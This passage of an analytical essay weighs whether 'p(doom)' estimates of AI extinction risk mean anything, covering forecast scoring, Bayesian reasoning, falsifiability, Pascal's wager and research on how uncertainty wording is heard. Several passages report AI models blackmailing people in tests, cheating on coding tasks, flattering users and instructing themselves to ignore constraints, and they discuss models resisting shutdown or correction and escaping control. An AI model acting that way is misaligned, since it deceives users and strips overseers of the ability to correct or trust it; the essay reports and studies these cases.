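Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about scoring with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and states every true probability. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to an event with a one in ten thousand chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score, and conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration in practice.

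The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower Brier scores are better. Let *p* be the true probability and *ε* G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ only when *p* is below *ε*, and F's average advantage on such a question is

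logarithmic: *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*))

Brier: (*ε* − *p*)²

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the advantage *d* is about *ε*²/4 under the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 under the Brier score. These are tiny amounts, and they have to show through the luck of which events happen to occur. If *V* is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one question each, a normal approximation gives the number of questions needed as

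*N* ≈ 1.645² × *V* / *d*²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail.

Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that F and G answer different sets of questions. Their luck is then independent, so *V* is the sum of the variances of their scores, or 1/2 for the logarithmic score and 7/90 for the Brier score. The resulting numbers are about two billion and two trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they kept only the powers of *ε* and dropped the constants, which is reasonable for a rough estimate.

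But people comparing forecasters would normally give them the same questions. F and G then get the same score on every question whose true probability is above 1%, so most of the luck cancels out. *V* falls to about *ε*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *ε*⁴/3 for the Brier score, and the number of questions needed falls with it.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
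| Questions needed if F and G answer different ones | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if they answer the same ones | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same, using only events with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The normal approximation slightly underestimates how many questions are needed. Among 108,000 questions, only about five of the events that separate F from G would happen, and a total that depends on so few of them doesn't follow a bell curve closely. Counting those events directly raises the number needed with the logarithmic score to about 140,000.

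Nobody will answer 100,000 questions with any care. But about 99% of them are wasted on events where F and G agree, and an organiser who asked only about very unlikely events would need little more than a thousand. That would be a large tournament but a possible one. The case that Narayanan and Kapoor start from, in which one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million, is easier still. Suppose that someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right the chance of that would be only

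0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About thirty such events would be enough to expose exaggeration by a forecaster who gives them 10%. By the same reasoning, it would take about 30,000 events to expose someone who says one in ten thousand when the truth is one in a million. But the public argument about AI is mostly between people who say 10% or more and people who say less than 1%, and a record on unlikely events could reveal a habitual error of that size.

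The scoring example therefore doesn't show that exaggeration is undetectable. The argument now rests only on the problem of the reference class. A forecaster may give sensible probabilities for coups and epidemics but absurd ones for superintelligence, and scoring their answers to a thousand questions about coups won't expose the error.

Forecasts about smaller AI disasters would be closer to the subject, and people can observe whether those disasters happen. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. In the project, AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of people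 who answered a similar mixture of questions. The Outlook's AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, which is incompatible with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that it kills everyone by 2036.

If the same forecasters turn out to be accurate about the smaller losses, their low figures for the largest ones will deserve only somewhat more weight. We can learn about large asteroids from small ones because the same physics governs both. We know of no such law connecting a billion-pound AI accident to the loss of control over a superintelligence, and many people who worry about loss of control expect it to work quite differently from such an accident.

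Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that she does best by reporting the mean. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she should report 5.05%. That is the right number for a decision because it is the chance she gives the event after allowing for her uncertainty, though it may look high to someone who expected a figure near 1%.

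### The Bayesian reply

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that we can measure how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea in the 1930s and showed that someone whose odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose she pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. She has paid £1.20 and will get back £1. Neither bet requires a record of how often it has rained on similar days. People who treat probabilities this way, and revise them as evidence comes in, are called Bayesians.

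People who decline to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to act on it. Suppose a town can spend £2 million on a barrier that would prevent £100 million of flood damage. If the council weighs the damage by its probability, the barrier is worth building when the chance of a flood is above 2%. A council that refuses to name a probability and doesn't build the barrier acts as though the chance were below 2%. Similarly, a government that leaves AI unrestricted because nobody can calculate the risk acts as though the risk were too small to justify restrictions.

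This shows only whether someone's implied probability is above or below a threshold, and only if she weighs outcomes by their probability. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends instead that people propose several courses of action, criticise each and choose the one that best survives the criticism. That is closer to how committees work. But one criticism of a flood barrier is that a flood is too unlikely to be worth the money, and the council can't assess that criticism without some idea of how likely a flood is.

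The best-known recent defence of such probabilities is Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). One of his arguments is that percentages can express differences that ordinary language obscures. Suppose experts conclude, without a formal model, that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the three are plainly not equally unlikely. A percentage distinguishes them, and a space agency might act differently on 5% than on 25%. The same reply applies to Gold, who wants AI researchers to explain the dangers without making up numbers (*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, 2026). A researcher who calls the danger serious without giving a number still implies that its probability isn't negligible, but the listener has to guess how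 high she thinks it is.

Alexander also points out that a probability doesn't measure how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we would give the same chance to a coin we knew was biased if we had no idea which way. Readers have to find out separately how much work went into a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Alexander could agree and answer that some hunches are better than others. His example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. When they give events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and a company that relied on their figures would do better than one that picked numbers at random.

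The example doesn't fully support his argument. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), grants that superforecasters' figures are useful because superforecasters make hundreds of short-term forecasts, many about events with precedents, and learn from the results. Good calibration across all those forecasts doesn't guarantee that a single forecast of an unfamiliar kind is reliable.

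Alexander tries to close this gap by arguing that even a person who knew nothing about AI would have a probability, 50%. That is hard to defend. If she divides the future into "everyone dies" and "someone survives" and treats the outcomes as equally likely, "everyone dies" gets 50%. If she divides it into "everyone dies", "people survive but lose control" and "people keep control", it gets 33%, and she has no basis for choosing between the two divisions. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom the essay cites, made a general version of this objection. Before we can give a one-off event a probability, we have to decide what kind of event it is, and different descriptions can lead to different numbers. Alexander's further point, that nobody is that ignorant, is easier to defend. We know that most technologies haven't threatened the world, and also that superintelligence differs from a minor invention.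 Such knowledge makes some numbers more reasonable than others, though it doesn't single one out.

The Cosmos Institute's main reply is that coherent beliefs can be wrong. De Finetti's rules forbid a person from assigning 60% to both rain and no rain, but they allow her to assign 95% to extinction and her neighbour to assign 5%, since neither would be certain to lose money by betting at those odds. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* raises a related doubt about whether the theorems Bayesians rely on guarantee the good results people hope for.

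This is correct, but evidence still limits what a coherent person can believe. Suppose one researcher puts the probability that advanced AI will escape control at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. Both then see a model do something they agree is twice as likely if advanced AI will escape control as if it won't. This factor of two, called the likelihood ratio, doubles each researcher's odds, which takes the first from 10% to about 18% and the second from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Both have responded correctly, but they are still far apart. About seven independent observations of the same strength would take even the second researcher past 10%.

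So people can use evidence to decide how far to revise a probability, but the initial probability remains a matter of judgement until a lot of evidence has come in. There isn't much evidence yet on extinction. The writer Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave answers between 1% and 25%. That range is much narrower than the 0% to 99% that the Cosmos Institute mentions, but still far too wide to treat the median as a measurement.

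Alexander compares a statement like Hubinger's to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither is an argument, but each is evidence that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, and we can go and read them. The two statements are of the same kind, but Hubinger's is weaker evidence. The climatologists' view rests on physical models that other people have checked against decades of temperatures. Hubinger's number rests on theoretical arguments and some laboratory results, so it adds little for someone who already knows those.

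### What could prove the warning wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the warnings on scientific grounds in a CNN article that Scripps News carried in September 2026. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said, adding that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false.

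Taken strictly, this would rule out weather forecasts. A dry day doesn't disprove a 70% chance of rain, and no single outcome can disprove any probability between 0 and 1. An outcome can still favour one estimate over another. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 95%, 10% and 0.1%, and humanity is still here in 2037. The first gave survival a 5% chance and the second gave it 90%, so survival favours the second estimate by 18 to 1. The Cosmos Institute is therefore wrong that no outcome could decide between 95% and 50%, since survival would favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1 if both had the same deadline. But survival favours 0.1% over 10% by only 1.11 to 1, which makes Khlaaf's complaint strong against Hubinger's number in particular. If that number is too high, survival will barely count against it, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to treat it as confirmation.

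The claims behind the warning are easier to test than the probability, because most of them have consequences that people could observe long before any catastrophe.

| Part of the warning | What people can observe beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become far more capable | Results on new and harder tasks | A long plateau despite more computing power |
| Training produces aims that developers did not intend | Deception or cheating, in tests and in ordinary use | Such behaviour disappearing as models become more capable |
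| More capable systems will resist correction | Attempts to avoid shutdown or retraining | Stronger models that people can correct as easily as weaker ones |
| AI will speed up its own development | The pace of research that AI carries out | Automated research without faster progress |
| Developers will get only one chance | Whether partial failures occur first, and whether the repairs last | Many partial failures that developers repair for good |
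| An uncontrolled superintelligence will kill everyone | Nothing direct | Nothing before such a system exists |

The first claim has already passed tests that it could have failed, as Alexander's dispute with Pinker over language models illustrated. The second is more contested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three critics, who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book relies on parables and that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares list observations in an online appendix, including Claude models that blackmailed people in tests and cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. They take these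 as signs that training produces "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are familiar human behaviors, and that models rarely show them.

If they are right about that, the theory is at least partly testable, because they have named observations that count against it. The difference between human and alien drives also matters less than they suggest, since a blackmailer with superhuman abilities would be dangerous even if his motives were familiar.

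Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive when they object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad behaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is very weak evidence about a model's aims, because developers trained the model to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The rules of probability support part of their objection. If seeing a model blackmail someone should make us more worried, then running the same test and seeing no blackmail should make us less worried. The two changes need not be the same size, since one case of blackmail may be stronger evidence than a thousand polite conversations, but the polite conversations must still count for something.

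Barnett and colleagues also point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because developers released them, found problems and fixed them. Since then, the CNN article reports, OpenAI has disclosed further cases of misbehaviour, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to ignore its normal constraints. To find out whether the problem is growing, researchers would need more than a few cases. They would have to measure how often misbehaviour occurs as models become more capable, and the results could count against either side.

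Yudkowsky and Soares reply that success with today's models proves little, because engineers can test their methods only while a system is too weak to defeat them, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long intermediate period in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers will be able to see whether such a period arrives and whether their repairs last through it, but they won't know in advance whether the final step is safe.

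The people who give the warning also decline to say exactly how everyone would die. According to the CNN article, Soares and others argue that the details don't matter because a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology as well, called this kind of argument handwaving. He argued that making and spreading a deadly virus takes far more than a design, and that laws and supply controls already stop people from building chemical weapons whose blueprints are on the internet. Khlaaf added that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet.

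Experts can investigate each of these routes, and their doubts should lower anyone's estimate for the ones they examine. Soares's position isn't unreasonable, though. A chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. But the novice's confidence comes from many games between strong players and weak ones, and we have no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Leaving the route open is a reason not to dismiss the danger just because each known route looks difficult, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

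The last row of the table also applies to sceptics. Someone who expects superintelligence but thinks people will keep control of it is making a claim that is just as hard to test beforehand. The Cosmos Institute recommends focusing on claims that tests could disprove, such as whether a given training method produces deception. It compares them to the hospital figures of early 2020. Epidemiologists fed those figures into models, then checked the results against actual deaths from covid-19. No such model exists for turning an AI's rate of deception into a chance of extinction.

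### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. Some people there consider extinction almost unimaginably bad because they count the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future, and they conclude that preventing it should always be society's first priority.

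The comparison has force when the probability is tiny. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

If the loss from a catastrophe is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every probability above zero. A 10% risk and a one-in-a-trillion risk then lead to the same advice, and evidence about the probability makes no difference. An enormous finite loss has almost the same effect. Tiny probabilities also tend to come in opposing pairs. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a pause in AI development saves humanity, there may be a similar chance that it dooms humanity, for example by delaying a defence against some other danger, and nobody can tell which is larger. The chance of a mistake in the calculation is also far greater than one in a trillion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, wrote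 that this kind of uncertainty often dominates when people assess improbable disasters.

None of this applies to a 10% risk. Even if we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 830 million lives. If Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is still 8.3 million. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than one in ten, and we don't consider that an example of Pascal's wager. The probability also matters again, because precautions that are justified at 10% may not be at 0.001%.

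Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the case for drastic measures doesn't depend on infinite stakes. They accept that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify such measures, so they insist that the estimates have no method behind them. This objection is that the figure is unreliable, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing to it.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to call for urgent research and precautions. That seems right if there are grounds for the 1%, but someone may pick that figure only because it feels like the smallest respectable number. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises the habit of assuming that an unprecedented disaster must have a chance of at least 1% or 5% because smaller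 disasters have happened. If the 1% means only "I can't rule it out", the true figure could be a thousand times smaller, and so could the expected loss.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, applies ordinary reasoning about expected loss. He is too uncertain to defend any particular estimate of the risk, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't require infinite stakes or an exact value of p(doom), but it does require an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk, and there is even less evidence for that than for the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the same difficulty about policy in general.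 To judge a restriction on AI, officials need to compare the danger with and without it, and a single p(doom) gives them neither figure.

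## How wording and format change the way a forecast is heard

Hubinger's estimate reached most people as two short sentences in a post or a headline, without an argument to examine, so they had only the wording to go by. Psychologists have studied several features of that wording: the verbs "believe" and "think", the first person, a percentage with no upper limit, and a number without an explanation. The experiments described below used sentences about Jesus and Brazil, football games, rising seas and a bus that ran over a dog. None used a warning about AI, so applying any of them to Hubinger's post is an extrapolation, and sometimes a large one.

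### "We really do earnestly believe"

Hubinger took "earnestly believe" from Coxon's post, but switched to "I personally think" for his own number.

People tend to use "believe" more for religious claims than for matters of fact. In *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann asked 344 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete 25 sentences with "thinks" or "believes", or the nearest pair of verbs in their own language. Ten sentences were about religious claims (Jesus Christ died for human sins) and 15 were about matters of fact (Brazil is in South America). People in every country chose "believes" more often for the religious sentences. The regression coefficient for the difference was 0.20 overall, 0.24 in the United States and 0.09 in Ghana. When a further 388 people could fill the gap with any words they liked, it was 0.13. These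 coefficients are mainly useful for comparing one experiment with another and aren't percentages of people.

In a third experiment, with 328 people, only the story before the final sentence changed. Kerry refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that drinking water cures headaches. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer does. Participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They chose "believes" more often for Terry and for the characters in four similar religious stories, with a coefficient of 0.10 overall and 0.15 in the United States. The difference didn't show up in rural Ghana. The choice of verb therefore depends partly on how a person holds an idea, not only on whether the idea is about God. But the effect was half as large once the content was the same.

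People used "believe" no more often for obscure facts, such as bronze containing more copper than tin, than for famous ones, so the word didn't just mean "less sure". They also weren't using it to distance themselves from the claim, since the devout Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu used it even more often for sentences from their own religion.

The participants knew the context when they chose a verb, so their choices don't show that people who hear "believe" infer a religious context. They therefore don't establish that Hubinger's "believe" made his warning sound like a creed, or that Sankar was responding to this when he called the view a cult. Even if listeners do make that inference, one word shouldn't change their minds much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers use "believe" for 60% of religious claims and 40% of factual ones, and "think" for the rest. Hearing "believe" then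 multiplies the odds that a claim is religious by 60/40, or 1.5. A listener who gave a 10% chance that an AI researcher was speaking from faith would go up to about 14%. Hubinger's "think" in the next sentence would multiply the odds by 40/60 and bring the listener back to 10%.

The effect could still be larger for someone who had already heard people compare AI safety to a religion, or who saw only a headline with "believe" in it. It could also be smaller, because Van Leeuwen and colleagues left open whether people use the same two verbs to separate more and less speculative scientific claims. If they do, "believe" might make a warning about superintelligence sound speculative, like a physicist's hunch about dark matter, and that would be much less damaging than sounding religious.

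"Really do" and "earnestly" emphasize the speaker's sincerity. That is a sensible answer to people who call the warnings marketing, but it doesn't help a listener who already accepts that Hubinger is sincere and wants to know his reasons. None of these experiments varied such words.

### "I personally think it is"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) argue in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* that people intuitively distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is about something they could in principle know, from aleatory uncertainty, which is about something random. In their account, words like "sure" and "confident" go with the first kind, and words like "chance" and "likely" go with the second. Someone who doesn't know whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile might say "I'm 75% sure that it is", but would sound odd saying "I think there's a 75% chance that it is". For two coin flips,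 it is more natural to say that there is a 75% chance of at least one head than to say "I'm 75% sure" of it.

This differs from the distinction between uncertainty in the speaker's mind and uncertainty in the world, though the two are easily confused. Ülkümen and colleagues separate them, and generally put "I think" or "I'd say" before "there is a 90% chance" so that both kinds of statement are openly personal. A quiz contestant who says "I think there's a 90% chance that I got that one right" is talking about her own knowledge, but she treats her answer as one of many, about nine in ten of which are correct.

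In 965 statements of uncertainty collected from the New York Times of 2008 and 2009, speakers who based a prediction on calculation or logic used "chance", "likely" or "probability" 94% of the time. Speakers who relied on intuition, or gave no basis, used them 51% of the time. These words were more common in statements about the future (71%) than in statements about the past (45%). Statements containing them were also more than twice as likely to include a number as statements with "sure" or "confident" (24% against 11%).

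Another of their experiments is more relevant to AI warnings because it tested listeners. Speakers used the two kinds of phrase for the same events. Listeners who heard that a speaker was "sure" to some degree inferred that the speaker had considered the particular case and had a feeling of knowing, but when they heard that there was some "chance", they inferred that the speaker had drawn on how often such things happen.

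Hubinger wrote only that "it is >10%", using neither word. News outlets added a noun. GDN Online, for example, reported "a greater than 10 per cent chance". If readers draw the same inference about AI as those listeners drew about other events, "chance" wrongly suggests to them that Hubinger consulted a record of similar cases. That might help explain why people outside the laboratories mistake a credence for a measured failure rate.

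But he could hardly have chosen the other phrase. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 154 students at the University of Southern California which sounded more natural for a series of events, "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance", and then had them fill in the number. The events ranged from the student's own grades to life on other planets. Overall the two phrases were equally popular, but students picked "chance" 68% of the time for events they gave 50% or less, and "sure" 62% of the time for events they gave more than 50%. How knowable they thought an event was mattered much less, with each extra point on a seven-point scale raising the use of "sure" by about three percentage points.

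"I'm 10% sure that AI will kill everyone" sounds strange, so a person who wants to report a low credence in a terrible event will nearly always use wording that suggests a frequency, whatever the credence is based on. This is an extrapolation, because the students chose phrases for ordinary events, not catastrophes.

Writing in the first person may have helped Hubinger with some readers. In other experiments, hearers judged an expert to be more knowledgeable when she said "I am 70% certain" than when she said "it is 70% certain". The result was the opposite for speakers without expertise. Readers who accept that a head of alignment science is an expert on whether AI will kill people might therefore think better of him for writing "I personally think", while those who consider the whole field a cult might treat him like a lay speaker and think worse of him.

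### "Greater than 10 percent"

Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* gave the figure as ">10%" and Fortune (2026) gave it as "greater than 10 percent", both without an upper limit. Speakers don't always lose trust when they admit uncertainty, but how they admit it seems to matter.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range around the figure lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to replace Hubinger's ">10%" with a range, but that range would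 be another judgement by Hubinger, whereas the range around an unemployment figure comes from the known error of a survey.

Sea-level forecasts are a closer comparison because they concern future harm. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed such forecasts to a national sample of 1,174 American adults. People who read the best and worst cases along with the most likely rise trusted the scientists more and accepted more of the message than people who read only the most likely rise. Adding only the worst case had no such benefit. Giving both cases also stopped helping when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

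By analogy, "between 10% and 40%" might earn more trust than "greater than 10%", provided that Hubinger would rule out anything above 40%. The analogy also suggests that Hinton reduced trust in his own 10% estimate when he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, although the remark was honest. Both inferences are untested, and they may not hold, because a range of sea levels describes outcomes that people can picture, such as water at the doorstep or at the window, while a range of probabilities for a single event describes the speaker's uncertainty about the probability itself, which listeners may not find reassuring.

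In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found little sign that people dislike advice because it is given as a probability. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark advisers down for giving ranges or numerical probabilities. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty. These results count against the suspicion, held by some defenders of AI risk warnings, that the public can't tolerate probabilities and wants a yes or a no.

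So the percentage itself is probably not what puts people off. But people accept uncertainty more easily in sports. Everyone knows the favourite sometimes loses, and the result arrives within days, so an adviser who says 70% sounds knowledgeable. Listeners who think extinction by AI is impossible may hear 10% as absurdly high rather than suitably modest. The studies also suggest that an adviser can sound confident without claiming to be certain. Hubinger's post did roughly that, with its exclamation mark and its "really do", but many people dismissed it anyway.

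### A probability that people accept but don't act on

A listener might agree that the chance is 10% and still see no reason to do anything. Gary Wells (1992) found a similar gap between probability and action in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*. His participants judged a civil case about which company's bus had run over a woman's dog. In one version, the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a witness who identified buses correctly 80% of the time said it was one of Blue's. In both versions, people put the probability that Blue was responsible at around 80%, well above the "more likely than not" that a civil case requires, but they were far more willing to hold the company liable when the evidence came from the witness.

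Wells argued that people want evidence that depends on what happened. If a rival's bus had hit the dog, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still have run 80% of the traffic.

Readers have the same difficulty with Hubinger's bare number, because for all they know he would have written it whether or not advanced AI will be safe. A report that a model blackmailed someone in a test can be more like the witness's testimony. If it is, Wells's result implies that people who dismiss a percentage will respond to the report, even if it doesn't change their estimate of the risk.

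There is good reason to doubt that the finding carries over completely, because the participants had to decide whether to blame someone. A court that held Blue liable because of its share of the traffic would make it pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, even though its rivals account for 20% of the traffic. People may have objected to that unfairness rather than to the statistics. Taking precautions against a future harm, such as buying house insurance, doesn't require blaming anyone. The reluctance Wells found therefore seems more likely to affect proposals that feel like a punishment, such as shutting down a company, than proposals to test its models.

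### Taking an expert's word or seeing the work

Hubinger's post was testimony, since it gave readers his word but no reasoning. Kim's (2025) University of Missouri dissertation, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, compared testimony with what she calls demonstrative evidence, which explains how researchers reached a conclusion. All the articles in her experiment warned that rising seas could flood Miami Beach almost daily by the end of the century. AI appeared only as a named author, with half of the articles attributed to ChatGPT and half to a fictional climate scientist.

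The 1,435 American participants each read one article. The testimonial version listed NASA and other institutions that support the forecast and quoted scientists on how strongly experts agree. The demonstrative version explained why warm water expands, how tide gauges and satellites measure the sea, and how climate models turn the measurements into forecasts. A control group read about Nobel Prizes. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with claims including one that rising seas seriously threaten Miami Beach.

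Reading either climate article raised agreement by 0.81 points over the control group. The demonstrative version, which explained the work, raised it by 0.20 points more than the testimonial one. That difference is about 0.13 standard deviations and explains less than half a percent of the variation between people. Most of the gain came from reading about the danger in either form.

The advantage was larger among people who trusted scientists less. It was 0.31 points for those one standard deviation below the average in trust, and it vanished for those one standard deviation above. This result may not extend to people who strongly distrust AI researchers, because the low-trust group scored about 4.3 on trust when the average was 5.5, so they were probably lukewarm about scientists rather than hostile. Kim recommends that future studies recruit committed sceptics. She also cites an earlier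 experiment by Kim and Liu (2024), in which people with no trust in climate scientists responded better to a message about scientific consensus than to an explanation of why scientists blame human activity for warming. Kim suggests that her own article worked better because it described instruments and methods, and that her measure of trust was broader. Either explanation could be right, and choosing between them would require testing both messages on the same sceptics.

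Readers didn't find the demonstrative article significantly more credible, but they felt less pushed by it. They agreed less, by 0.32 points, with statements such as "The news article tried to manipulate me", and people who felt less pushed accepted more of the forecast. Kim concludes that demonstrative evidence persuades mainly by leaving readers free to make up their own minds. By her figures, though, feeling less pushed accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.20-point advantage, and the causation could run the other way, since people who reject an article may call it manipulative afterwards. The testimonial article was also more forceful than it needed to be. Its experts called the science "unequivocal" and the conclusions "indisputable", so some readers may have disliked the tone rather than the reliance on experts.

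One of Kim's pilot tests suggests that readers may not notice when an explanation is missing. People who read an early version of the testimonial article rated it 5.00 on the seven-point scale for explaining the data and methods in detail, while people who read the demonstrative article rated theirs 5.13. A clear difference appeared only after Kim revised the articles to make the contrast starker. Likewise, readers of a news story that quotes several worried AI researchers may think they have heard the argument when they have heard only that the researchers are worried.

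A demonstrative warning about AI could describe what the researchers asked a model to do, what it did instead, and how they ruled out an innocent explanation. Given Kim's results, it is reasonable to expect readers to receive such a warning slightly better. But her article could explain how the forecast follows from tide gauge readings, because climate models connect the two. No such model connects an AI demonstration to Hubinger's 10%, so even if the demonstration were honest, readers would still have to take his word for the number.

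It might not change what people want governments to do, either. Neither of Kim's climate articles raised support for policies such as carbon taxes, compared with the article about Nobel prizes. She thinks this is partly because the articles never explained how any policy would reduce the flooding. Hubinger's two sentences don't mention a policy.

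## Motivated scepticism and distrust of the speaker

Readers can still guess what policies people who share Hubinger's worry will want, such as limits on how fast companies may build AI. A reader who would hate those limits, or who has her savings in AI shares, has a reason to hope he is wrong. Psychologists call it motivated scepticism if that hope leads her to demand stronger proof from him than she would for good news. But she may also doubt him regardless of her hopes, because she thinks he would have said 10% whatever he had seen. An onlooker would have trouble telling these two reasons apart, as many experimenters do.

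### How people examine an unwelcome claim

Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate use whatever way of thinking seems best suited to the problem, while people who want to reach a particular conclusion use the one most likely to lead them there.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people examine evidence for longer when it points to a conclusion they don't want. They asked participants to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept searching for something nice to say, whereas those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had people test themselves for an enzyme deficiency by dipping a strip of paper in their saliva. The strip never changed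 colour. People who had been told that this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than people who had been told it meant they were healthy. Repeating a worrying test is sensible, but the people with good news also had reason to check, because wrongly believing you are healthy is dangerous too.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for the same habit in politics. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. After measuring the students' opinions, they showed them four arguments for each side, taken from campaign groups and party platforms, and asked them to rate each argument's strength from 0 to 100. They told the students to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy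 to other students.

Students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge used scales from 0 to 1 for each student's opinion and for the balance of her ratings of the arguments for and against. The balance shifted by between 0.33 and 0.47 from one end of the opinion scale to the other, depending on the issue and the experiment.

Some students also worked harder on the arguments they disliked. The average student spent a second or two longer on them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the best-informed students and those with the strongest opinions spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25% to 50%. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they commented far more on arguments against their view, and nearly all of these comments tried to refute the argument. Students could also choose eight arguments to read from a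 board of 16 labelled by source. Well-informed opponents of gun control typically opened six from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

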